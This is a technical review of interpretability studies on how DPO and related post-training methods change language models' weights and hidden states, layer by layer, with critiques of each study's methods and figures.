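To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. They picked out the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The strongest of these raised the probability of swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2 had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one of the value vectors from the last layer's hidden state lowered the score to 0.305.

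The DPO dataset had 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Training had instead shifted the residual stream, which is the input to the toxic neurons, by a similar vector on every prompt. The shift was away from those neurons' keys, so they activated less.

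This shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative coefficient instead of zero. If that coefficient is −0.05 and training moves the neuron's value vector by a distance ε in one direction, the neuron's contribution moves by 0.05ε in the opposite direction. One such change is negligible, but more than 70,000 value vectors precede layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons. In the layers just before layer 19, most value vectors had moved in the direction that adds to the shift. The change was therefore confined in direction but spread across many layers and neurons. A later neuron-level study disputes how much of the fall in toxicity this account explains.

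Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10, which raised the toxicity score back to 0.458 without increasing perplexity. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. The test shows that the toxic neurons still work, but multiplying a key by 10 does not change which inputs have a positive dot product with it. It makes the neuron respond at least ten times as strongly wherever it still fires, and the same amplification might also have made the original GPT-2 more toxic.

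The training data may also have favoured a change along one direction. The chosen answers were GPT-2's own continuations, and the rejected ones came from GPT-2 while the toxicity probe steered its hidden states. The two answers in a pair therefore differed mainly in one property, defined by a single probe, whereas ordinary preference data reward accuracy, tone, length and much else at once.

Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if training updated only late layers, or layers added for the purpose. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, which freezes all the original layers and the output matrix and applies DPO to a single added layer. This design can test whether one layer is enough to learn a preference, but not whether ordinary DPO, which can change every layer, would use only one.

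### Refusal as a filter, and DPO as a steering vector

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result of *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) as a small refusal filter that safety training adds on top of an instruction-tuned model. The filter leaves harmless prompts almost unchanged but sends the hidden states of unsafe prompts into the null space of a weight matrix W, which is the set of inputs x for which Wx = 0.

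A very small change can create such a filter. Let u be a unit vector in the direction typical of unsafe requests, and suppose training replaces W with W − Wuuᵀ. The new matrix maps u to zero but gives the same output as before for every input perpendicular to u, so the change is confined to one direction and affects only inputs with a component along it.

Raina and colleagues go further and argue that DPO amounts to adding one vector to the hidden states. Their derivation starts from the output layer. If each answer is a single token, then

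$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

where h is the final hidden state and e_w and e_l are the output vectors of the two tokens. The quickest way to widen this margin is to push h along e_w − e_l. For longer answers, however, the log-probability is a sum over many tokens, each with its own hidden state, and e_w − e_l is different for every pair of tokens. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee one shared direction, and the case for it has to come from measurement.

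In one study, researchers trained LLaMA 2 7B with DPO on two collections of human preferences and recorded how the final hidden state changed on held-out prompts. The cosine between each prompt's change and the average change was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. In a singular value decomposition of the changes, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. Squaring the cosines shows that between 8 and 15 per cent of a typical prompt's squared change lies outside the average direction. If the changes also have similar lengths, linear CKA would miss most of the effect, because it is unaffected by a shift shared by all prompts.

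Raina and colleagues also subtracted the shared vector from the trained model's hidden states, and the model's behaviour returned almost to that of the original. They present this as causal evidence. At the final layer, however, the result adds little to the cosines, because subtracting the average change nearly restores the original hidden states, which determine the output. It is also unclear which vector they subtracted, because the paper uses one symbol for both the average change in hidden states and the average of e_w − e_l. The experiment started from a pretrained model, so the shared vector may partly reflect a switch from continuing text to answering questions, which SFT would normally produce before DPO.

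In a layer-by-layer analysis, the variety of directions in the hidden states dropped from about layer 22 onwards, and one direction dominated in layers 22 to 30.

### Chaudhury's patching study

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached a different conclusion about where the change occurs. Chaudhury compared Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers numbered 0 to 15, with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, the preference margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the Instruct model, let the remaining layers run, and recorded how much the margin grew. The increase was largest in a narrow band of middle layers and small in early and late ones.

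A second analysis asked which layers' changes predict the gain. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how far the final token's hidden state differed between the two models at each layer, and then fitted a LASSO regression:

$$\min_w \|Y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

Y holds the gains from patching and X holds the distances, with one column per layer. The second term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which makes many of them exactly zero. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, −0.18.

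The third experiment tested how many directions are needed to produce the effect. Chaudhury took the Instruct model's hidden states at layer 9, kept only their four largest components and patched the result into the base model. The average gain was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full hidden states. Chaudhury concludes from these results that alignment is sparse, directional and low-rank, at least in this pair of models. In further tests, patching in hidden states from the chosen answers raised the margin and patching in those from the rejected answers lowered it, which fits the idea that direction matters.

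However, the comparison does not isolate preference optimisation, because the two models differ by everything Meta did after pretraining. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure. Without a checkpoint from between the training stages, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Even with one, a patching peak would not show which layers training had changed, because a patched hidden state includes the changes from all earlier layers.

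The regression supports this view less strongly than it appears to. The negative coefficient means that pairs whose hidden states differed more at layer 8 gained less from patching, which is unexpected if that layer carries the preference. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated because the residual stream carries differences forward, so selecting one layer out of 16 does not mean that the other 15 are irrelevant. With only 80 pairs, LASSO might also select a different layer in another sample.

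The low-rank result is also reported inconsistently. The four components hold about 15 per cent of the variance according to the text, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the simplified hidden states were almost identical to the full ones and should have the same effect. The components also describe the Instruct model's hidden states, not the difference between the two models. A few directions often account for most of the variance in a language model's hidden states, with or without preference training. A better test would apply the same decomposition to the difference.

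The size of the gain is also hard to explain. If 160 is in natural-log units, patching multiplied the odds in favour of the chosen answer by more than 10⁶⁹. The finding that late layers contribute little makes this harder to explain. The last layer's hidden states almost completely determine the output, so copying all of them from the Instruct model should give the base model nearly the Instruct model's margin. If that patch had little effect, the two models already had similar margins, and the middle-layer patches raised the margin above the Instruct model's own. The base model's later layers may respond abnormally to another model's hidden states, or the patches may have covered only some of the tokens.

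### SPINAL and the final layers

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) places the effect of DPO in the last ten layers, typically layers 21 to 30. It describes every layer with two scores.

The contraction score, α, is meant to rise when the hidden states concentrate in fewer directions. Das and colleagues compute the singular values of the hidden states for a batch of 64 prompts, order them from largest to smallest, and fit a power law to how quickly they fall. The fit skips the largest tenth of the values, so with 64 prompts α does not describe the six strongest directions.

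The transport score, L, measures how much the model's prediction changes from one layer to the next. Multiplying a layer's hidden state by the output matrix gives a probability p_ℓ(y) for each next token y, as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ. The score for that layer is

$$L_\ell = 2\arccos\left(\sum_y \sqrt{p_\ell(y)\, p_{\ell+1}(y)}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. It is 0 if the two layers make the same prediction and π if their predictions have no token in common. Suppose one layer gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the next gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then 0.894 and L is 0.93.

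To compare a DPO model with its base model, they add the rise in α to the fall in L over the last ten layers:

$$\Delta = \sum_{\ell=L_{\max}-9}^{L_{\max}} \left[(\alpha_\ell^{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha_\ell^{\mathrm{base}}) - \frac{L_\ell^{\mathrm{DPO}} - L_\ell^{\mathrm{base}}}{\pi}\right]$$

where L_max is the number of layers. Δ was positive in all five model families they tested, from 0.119 for Qwen to 0.184 for Phi-2. Their overall SPINAL score is a weighted sum of Δ, a measure of how smoothly the two scores change between layers, and the share of the squared training gradient that fell in the last ten layers.

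The gradient share is the most direct evidence of where DPO acted on the weights. The last ten layers received 56 to 64 per cent of the squared gradient. In a 30-layer model, an even split would give them 33 per cent, so they received almost twice their share. More than a third still fell in earlier layers, so the gradient was concentrated in the last ten layers but not confined to them. Calculating the gradient share requires logs from the training run, so outsiders cannot reproduce the full score from released checkpoints.

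The contraction result depends on which of the paper's two definitions of α the code followed. In the abstract, α is the rate at which log σ_k falls with log k. In the method section and the step-by-step recipe, Das and colleagues fit σ_k ∝ k^(−1/α), which makes α the reciprocal of that rate. If the singular values fall as k⁻², α is 2 under the abstract's definition and 0.5 under the recipe's. Under the recipe's definition, a rise in α means that the singular values fall more slowly, which is the opposite of contraction.

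The overall scores do not match the stated formula either. With the published weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, Phi-2's components give about 0.44, but the paper reports 0.779. The paper also gives base models scores of 0.40 to 0.46, although Δ compares a model with its own base and the gradient share comes from DPO training, which base models have not had.

Das and colleagues also chose the last ten layers in advance, so a positive Δ shows that the scores moved in the expected direction there, but not that they moved more than elsewhere. Repeating the measurement on other groups of layers would test this, but the paper leaves that for future work. In its one layer-by-layer comparison, α changed most in the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, but this was again between a base and an Instruct model. In a separate test, randomising the last ten layers of Phi-2 cut Δ from 0.184 to 0.051. Randomising those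 layers would disrupt the predictions of almost any model, so the drop is little evidence about DPO in particular.

Das and colleagues found that models with higher SPINAL scores tended to comply less with harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.85), but they tested only ten models, five of them base models. They treat the correlation as a secondary check and do not claim that the final layers cause aligned behaviour.

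### How many weights change

There is also evidence from the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after SFT. Their Tülu 3 8B comparison isolates the preference stage because it runs from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and 81.4 per cent of that model's weights stayed the same.

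They then repeated training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. For DPO, the resulting model matched the original run in 94 per cent of its weights and averaged slightly higher on a set of reasoning tests, at 41.9 per cent against 40.3. Across two DPO runs with different random seeds, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

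Only some of the weights changed, but they were spread evenly over almost all layers and matrices, which gives no support to the idea that only a few layers change. The exception was the normalisation weights, which hardly moved. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates were nearly full-rank, reaching 99.8 per cent of the maximum in Tülu 3 8B. This is limited evidence against a low-dimensional change, because a direction with a minute effect adds as much to the rank as one with a large effect, and a matrix with scattered non-zero entries usually has close to full rank.

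The finding faces at least two challenges, the first of which is rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 1/64 and 1/32 are about 0.00012 apart. If training changes a weight of 0.02 by 0.00005, the saved copy keeps its old value. Some of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have received changes too small to record. Rounding also affects the retraining experiment, in which all the weights of the two models agreed to within 0.0001. Weights smaller than 1/64 can move by a full step in this format and still pass that test, so we would need to know how many weights stayed within 0.0001 of the starting model.

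The second challenge comes from the paper's own results for Zephyr 7B β, in which DPO left only about 7 per cent of weights unchanged, no more than SFT typically does. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, arguing that updates are sparse when the model trains on answers like those it would already give, either because it generated them or because SFT had covered the same data. The penalty for departing from the reference model made little difference in a pair of GRPO runs, where 69.8 per cent of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. This doesn't rule out Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty keeps changes small and spread out, because the comparison measures how many weights changed and not the size of the changes.

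*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the sparse updates. It approximates the model as linear in its weights near the starting point and shows that DPO then moves towards a solution that depends on only a few of the preference pairs. The gradient for each pair is the difference between the gradients of its two answers, which cancels much of what the answers share. The cancellation is exact for an identical opening but only partial after the answers diverge, because the same word then follows different text. The form of the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because Zephyr was also trained with DPO and nearly all its weights changed.

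Even if the weight updates are sparse, a monitor can infer little from this about hidden states, because a few changed weights in every matrix can alter the hidden state of every token at every layer.

### Middle layers or final layers

The studies that look for a local change put it in different places.

| Study | Models compared | What it measured | Where it found the change |
|---|---|---|---|
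| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium before and after DPO | Weights, neuron activity and shift in the residual stream | One main direction, built up over many layers |
| Raina and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B before and after DPO | Directions of change in hidden states | One main direction, clearest in layers 22 to 30 |
| Chaudhury | Llama 3.2 1B base and Instruct | Effect of replacing one layer's hidden states | Middle layers, around layer 8 of 16 |
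| Das and colleagues | Five model families, base and aligned | Spread of hidden states, change in predictions, gradients | Last ten layers |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Public models before and after a training stage | Share of weights that changed | A minority of weights, in nearly all layers |

The disagreement remains when layers are compared by relative depth, because layer 8 of 16 is about halfway through a model while layers 21 to 30 are the last third. Differences in method explain more of it. Das and colleagues calculated their main score only for the final layers, and their transport score depends on the output matrix, which the model normally applies only after the last layer. Changes from earlier layers also accumulate in the residual stream, so hidden states can differ most at the end of the network even if training acted near the start, as happened when Wu trained only the lookup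 table. Patching tends to identify other layers, because its effect depends on how the remaining layers of the base model process their input.

The evidence for the final layers is also less independent than it appears, because *D-STEER* and *SPINAL* share three authors (Chadha, Jain and Das).

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear probe could distinguish preferred from rejected answers in three models, each trained with six methods. Across models and training methods, the probes did best in early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers, so this pattern may reflect how transformers process text more than what preference training changed. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO and ORPO made the two kinds of answer harder to separate than in the base model. This is some evidence against the idea that DPO adds a clean preference direction, although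 training could have moved hidden states along a direction that the probe did not use.

None of these studies applied both patching and SPINAL's scores to the same pair of checkpoints. Das and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment that would train one model with updates restricted to the final layers and another with those layers frozen. If the second model learned the same preferences, training would not need to change the final layers, and the pattern there could result from changes earlier in the network.

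## The view that the change reaches most of the network

Other researchers think preference optimisation reorganises hidden states across most of the network. If they are right, someone who monitors only a few layers or directions will miss much of the change, because many small shifts can add up to a large effect.

There is good reason to expect preference optimisation to change most of the network, because the gradient of the DPO loss reaches every layer and nothing in the loss favours changing a few places over many. Ordinary preference data also reward many qualities at once, and changing a single direction is unlikely to improve them all. Even the sparse weight updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found were spread over nearly every layer. But weight changes do not establish how widely the hidden states change, so this view needs evidence from studies of directions, features and neurons.

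### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

The main evidence about directions comes from Li and colleagues, who tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The decay exponent fell during DPO, which also means that variance spread more evenly over the available directions. This is hard to reconcile with Raina and colleagues' finding that one direction dominated the late layers after DPO, although they trained a different model and did not start from an SFT checkpoint.

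Li and colleagues connect the later fall in effective rank with less varied answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, they gave the model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the DPO model with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. They describe their findings as primarily correlational, so the narrower hidden states may not be why the answers became less varied. Because the direction of change reversed, monitoring that compares only the SFT and final models could show little net change in effective rank, even though it moved during both later stages.

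They also suggest that the expansion under SFT and DPO improves the fit to the training data but reduces robustness on other data. Their experiment used only SFT. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining and trained each one separately on two sets of conversations. The choice of training set mattered more for later checkpoints, which had higher effective rank. The win rate of one resulting model against the other fell from 14 to 9 per cent. However, the later checkpoints had also had more pretraining, so effective rank may not explain the difference.

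A rise in effective rank does not require change in many directions. In the worked example, stretching one of 100 coordinates tenfold cut effective rank from 100 to 20. Training that shrank that coordinate back would return effective rank to 100 by changing only one direction. This could happen in practice, because language models often have a few directions with very large variance. The lower decay exponent is some evidence against this explanation, because the exponent describes how variance falls off across many directions, not just the largest.

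The result also provides little evidence about depth, because Li and colleagues measured the last token at the last layer of a single model. They found similar patterns at other layers, but checked this only for pretraining. Repeating the measurement elsewhere takes about 10,000 text samples by their estimate, and the computation required grows with the square of the hidden state's width.

### The likeness to contrastive learning

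To explain why DPO would raise effective rank, Li and colleagues compare it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to score a matching example above non-matching ones. Write r_w for β times the chosen answer's log-ratio and r_l for β times the rejected answer's. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) = -\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}$$

The right-hand side is a standard contrastive loss with one negative example. Earlier researchers found that contrastive training raises effective rank in image models, because the network keeps learning features that help to tell examples apart. Li and colleagues expect DPO to do the same.

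The equation is exact, but the conclusion about hidden states rests on an analogy. Contrastive image methods such as SimCLR compute each score from the similarity of two of the network's own vectors, so the loss acts directly on how those vectors are arranged. DPO computes its scores from the probabilities of whole answers, and many arrangements of hidden states can give the same probabilities. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified linear model mathematically, but they use it to explain the phases of pretraining.

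The number of directions DPO needs should also depend on the data. A model can separate one chosen answer from one rejected answer by moving along a single direction. If every pair differs in the same property, as in Lee and colleagues' toxicity data, that direction may be enough for all of them. Pairs that differ in many ways would need more directions. If so, the findings of a single shift in GPT-2 and a wider spread in Tülu could both be correct for their own data. Training one model on both kinds of pairs would test this.

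Effective rank also rose during SFT, which has no rejected answers, so the rise does not require paired answers. Part of the rise during DPO may come from something both stages share, such as further training on conversations.

### Six losses on the same solutions

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared DPO with five other ways of learning from existing answers. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. For their data, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong.

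SFT trained the model to imitate all the solutions, and RFT only the correct ones. RIFT weighted each solution by its reward, while Offline GRPO weighted it by how its reward compared with the average for the same problem. DFT multiplied the loss on each token by the probability the model gave that token. DPO trained the model on pairs of solutions. Every run used rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices and the same random seed, and the main comparison uses the checkpoints from step 1,000.

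The updates from SFT, RFT and RIFT pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.97 or higher. DPO's update had a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with each of them. Its effective rank was also higher, averaging 24.5 out of a possible 32, compared with about 16 for SFT.

Nikolich and colleagues then ran 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, through the trained models and compared their hidden states. CKA between the SFT and RIFT models stayed above 0.99 at every layer. CKA between the DPO model and the Offline GRPO and DFT models started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, CKA for these pairs fell to about 0.62 in the final third of the network.

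### How far the DPO model had moved

The 0.45 figure compares the DPO model with other trained models, not with the starting model. It therefore doesn't measure how much DPO changed the model, because a gap between two trained models can come from a change in either one.

The other models seem to have moved further, since DPO's weight update was about 13 times smaller than SFT's. If the two updates were perpendicular and DPO's had length 1, the squared distance between the resulting weights would be 13² + 1² = 170, of which SFT's update would contribute 169. Hidden states need not change in proportion to weights, so this is not conclusive, but it makes DPO an unlikely source of most of the gap.

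Accuracy on GSM8K also suggests that DPO changed the model less. The table includes a later run of online GRPO, which trains the model on answers it generates during training instead of a fixed set.

| Model | Cosine of its update with SFT's | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 94.0% |
| SFT | 1 | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 87.3% |
| DPO | 0.06 | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | 0.03 | 93.7% |

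Nikolich and colleagues emphasise that DPO was the most accurate of the six methods, but the starting model was just as accurate, so DPO mostly avoided the loss that the others caused. Elsewhere they give DPO's accuracy as 93.5 per cent, which leads to the same conclusion. Their results on the harder AIME26 problems are too unstable to add much. They report both 30.0 and 13.3 per cent for DPO, or nine and four correct answers out of 30.

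Like DPO's, online GRPO's update was small and nearly perpendicular to SFT's. SFT, RFT and RIFT all train the model to write like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which could explain why their updates are similar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote both solutions in each DPO pair, so much of its style would cancel in the comparison, and online GRPO never trains on its text.

Nikolich and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of models and measured the loss on the correct final answer. They report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO, which would suggest that the two had reached separate solutions. A barrier is normally a peak higher than both ends, but their three values, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, rise steadily to the DPO model's own loss. They also scored the answer immediately after the question, with no reasoning in between. The DPO model tends to reason at length first, so it gives an immediate answer a low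 probability even when it would eventually get the problem right.

The CKA between each trained model and the starting model is missing. Nikolich and colleagues have released their adapters and analysis scripts, so other researchers could calculate it without repeating the training.

### Seeds, learning rates and data

A low cosine between weight updates can also be misleading. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a second random seed, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. At the lowest rate, the two SFT runs differed in direction about as much as DPO and SFT did. Yet a model with weights halfway between those of the two SFT runs had almost the same loss as either, so the runs had reached essentially the same solution.

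The cause is the way LoRA starts. Each update is a product BA, in which A picks out directions in the layer's input and B determines what the layer adds to its output. A starts with random values, so different seeds make the update respond to different input directions. To separate the two sides, Nikolich and colleagues approximated each update by its largest component:

$$\Delta W \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

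Here v₁ is the main input direction, u₁ is the main output direction and σ₁ is the strength of the component. The cosine between the two seeds was only 0.07 for the input directions but 0.99 for the output directions.

This makes the output directions a better guide to whether two methods do the same thing. Their average cosine between DPO and SFT was 0.11. The runs shared a seed, so different random starts cannot explain the low similarity. This is the study's strongest evidence that DPO changed the model differently from SFT, but it does not show that DPO changed more of the network.

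The learning rate is another confound. DPO used a rate ten times lower than the other methods because training diverged at higher rates. In the SFT runs, a tenfold increase made the update about three times longer and changed its direction, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the old and new updates. If DPO responded similarly, the learning rate would explain a factor of about 3 in the 13-fold difference in size. It would probably not explain all of the difference in direction, since 0.55 is far above 0.06.

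DPO also had less data, about 1,800 pairs compared with about 75,000 solutions for the other methods. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps would cover the pairs about 18 times but less than half of the solutions. Repeated training on a small set could produce an unusual update with any loss function. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge both differences and leave a comparison at matched learning rates to later work.

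### Comparisons with the starting model

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares each trained model with its own starting point, using crosscoders on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six training methods kept most of the original features. DPO changed the direction of more of the shared features, ORPO weakened many of them, and PPO and SimPO left the geometry largely intact. The pattern varied between model families, so the training method alone does not determine how features change.

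The paper attributes the damage from DPO and ORPO to their use of differences between paired answers. But SimPO also trains on pairs and left the features mostly unchanged. Some of ORPO's effect may reflect a failed run, since the Llama model's conversation quality score dropped from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. The crosscoders used hidden states averaged over three neighbouring layers, so the result describes change across features and cannot show how much of the network's depth changed.

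The closest comparison for how change varies with depth comes from SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B, and deliberately left out DPO. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end of the network. Late layers can therefore change more than the others even without preference optimisation.

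Zhao and colleagues' lowest CKA is much higher than the 0.45 in Nikolich and colleagues' study, but the figures are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues averaged hidden states over all tokens in each text and used larger samples. They also studied different models, and OLMo 2 lacks the extreme values that can distort CKA in some Qwen models.

Their results also show why the last layer is a poor proxy for the others. In both base and SFT models, effective rank stayed high through the middle of the network and collapsed in roughly the last fifth. Li and colleagues took their measurements from the layer at the end of that collapse, so DPO could affect the middle layers quite differently.

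The layers that change most may not be the most useful ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo 2 7B into five blocks of layers and applied LoRA to different combinations. Training only one of the inner blocks gave 37.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 28 per cent for all layers. In OLMo 2 1B, training only the top block gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all layers. The last layers may therefore change a lot partly because the output is computed there.

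*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the effects of SFT and DPO more directly, using a probe to test how well OLMo 2 7B kept track of information within a prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The model's recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, and then only to 49 after DPO. One probe cannot rule out wide changes in other information, but anyone who compared only the base and final models could credit preference optimisation with an improvement that came almost entirely from SFT.

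### Toxicity spread over many neurons

The best-known example of the local view is the fall in GPT-2's toxicity, which Lee and colleagues attributed to a shift that makes a small set of toxic neurons less active. In the most direct reply, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested how much those neurons contribute. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same 24,576 pairs.

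In each original model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors pointed most closely along a toxicity probe. They then set those neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If the neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did under DPO. The fourth column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the result of a second test, in which they patched a much larger set of neurons.

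| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Larger set patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent or less in the other two models. The value vectors barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.99 between the vectors before and after training, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. But activations shifted slightly in neurons throughout the network.

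To see how these shifts add up, Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its value vector and projected the result onto the probe. This contribution to toxicity fell in 52 to 58 per cent of neurons and rose in the rest. The neurons in which it fell are the larger set in the table and belong to four groups.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share of the set, GPT-2 | Share of the set, Llama 3.1 |
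|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

In the last group, the negative activation reverses a vector that points away from toxicity, so the neuron adds a little toxicity. If DPO moves the activation from −0.10 to −0.05, the neuron adds half as much. Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons belong to the group in the first row, which makes up only a small part of the set in GPT-2.

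Patching all four groups lowered toxicity at least as far as DPO in two models and nearly as far in the others. However, Yang and colleagues chose these neurons because their contributions to toxicity had fallen. Even random shifts would lower the contributions of about half the neurons, and patching only that half would tend to reduce toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons whose contributions had risen, GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.853. They also found almost no correlation between how far a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its value vector matched the probe. A useful control would be to apply random shifts of the same size, select neurons in the same way and measure how much toxicity falls. This selection problem does not affect the finding that the 256 toxic neurons explain little, because Yang and colleagues chose those neurons by their value vectors, not by how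 they had changed.

A further experiment shows that small shifts across many neurons can be enough to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 per cent of the original models' neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the text overlapped less with reference passages from Wikipedia. The result does not prove that DPO works this way, but it removes one reason to expect that every large change in behaviour comes from a few strongly altered neurons.

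The study measures toxicity along a single direction, so it provides limited evidence about how many directions are involved. When Yang and colleagues used three toxic directions in GPT-2, about 74 per cent of neurons became less toxic along one and more toxic along another, so the four-group classification no longer worked. They also trained their probe on the last layer, which may partly explain why later layers seemed to reduce toxicity most.

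Their main result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding of one dominant shift in the residual stream, because many neurons can each add a small amount along the same direction. In Gemma 2 2B, a monitor that tracked only the 256 toxic neurons would have covered about 2.5 per cent of DPO's effect on toxicity. Projecting the residual stream onto the probe would have measured the combined contribution of all the neurons along that direction, without identifying which neurons produced it.

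## Whether a local change can be told from a broad one

We can't tell from a drift profile alone whether training changed one layer or many, because a change in one layer carries forward to every later one. To find out, we have to separate the effect of each layer's new weights from the effect of the changed input it receives.

### Splitting the difference at each block

A block is everything that one layer computes and adds to the residual stream. Let h_ℓ be the earlier checkpoint's hidden states after block ℓ, for all the tokens in a text, and let f_ℓ(h) be what the block adds when its input is h. Then h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}). The same symbols with a prime describe the later checkpoint, and d_ℓ = h′_ℓ − h_ℓ is the difference between the two. Subtracting one checkpoint's equation from the other's gives the new difference that arises at block ℓ:

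$$d_\ell - d_{\ell-1} = f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Adding and subtracting f′_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), the new block's output on the old input, splits this into two terms:

$$d_\ell - d_{\ell-1} = \underbrace{f'_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{weight term}} + \underbrace{f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f'_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{input term}}$$

The change in what a block adds to the residual stream splits exactly into a weight term and an input term. The weight term is the change from replacing the old block with the new one while keeping the old input. The input term is the further change from then giving the new block its new input. The two terms summed over all blocks, plus any difference in the token embeddings, equal the whole difference at the last layer. The calculation takes about three forward passes: one through each model, and one in which each new block processes the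 input of its old counterpart.

Suppose a model has 32 blocks and training changes only block 10. The first nine blocks have the same weights and the same input in both checkpoints, so both terms are zero. Block 10 also receives the same input, but its new weights add a vector v. The later blocks have unchanged weights but respond to the changed input. If each response adds 5 per cent of the incoming difference, the difference grows as follows.

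| Block | Weight term | Input term | Difference after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | v | 0 | v |
| 11 | 0 | 0.05v | 1.05v |
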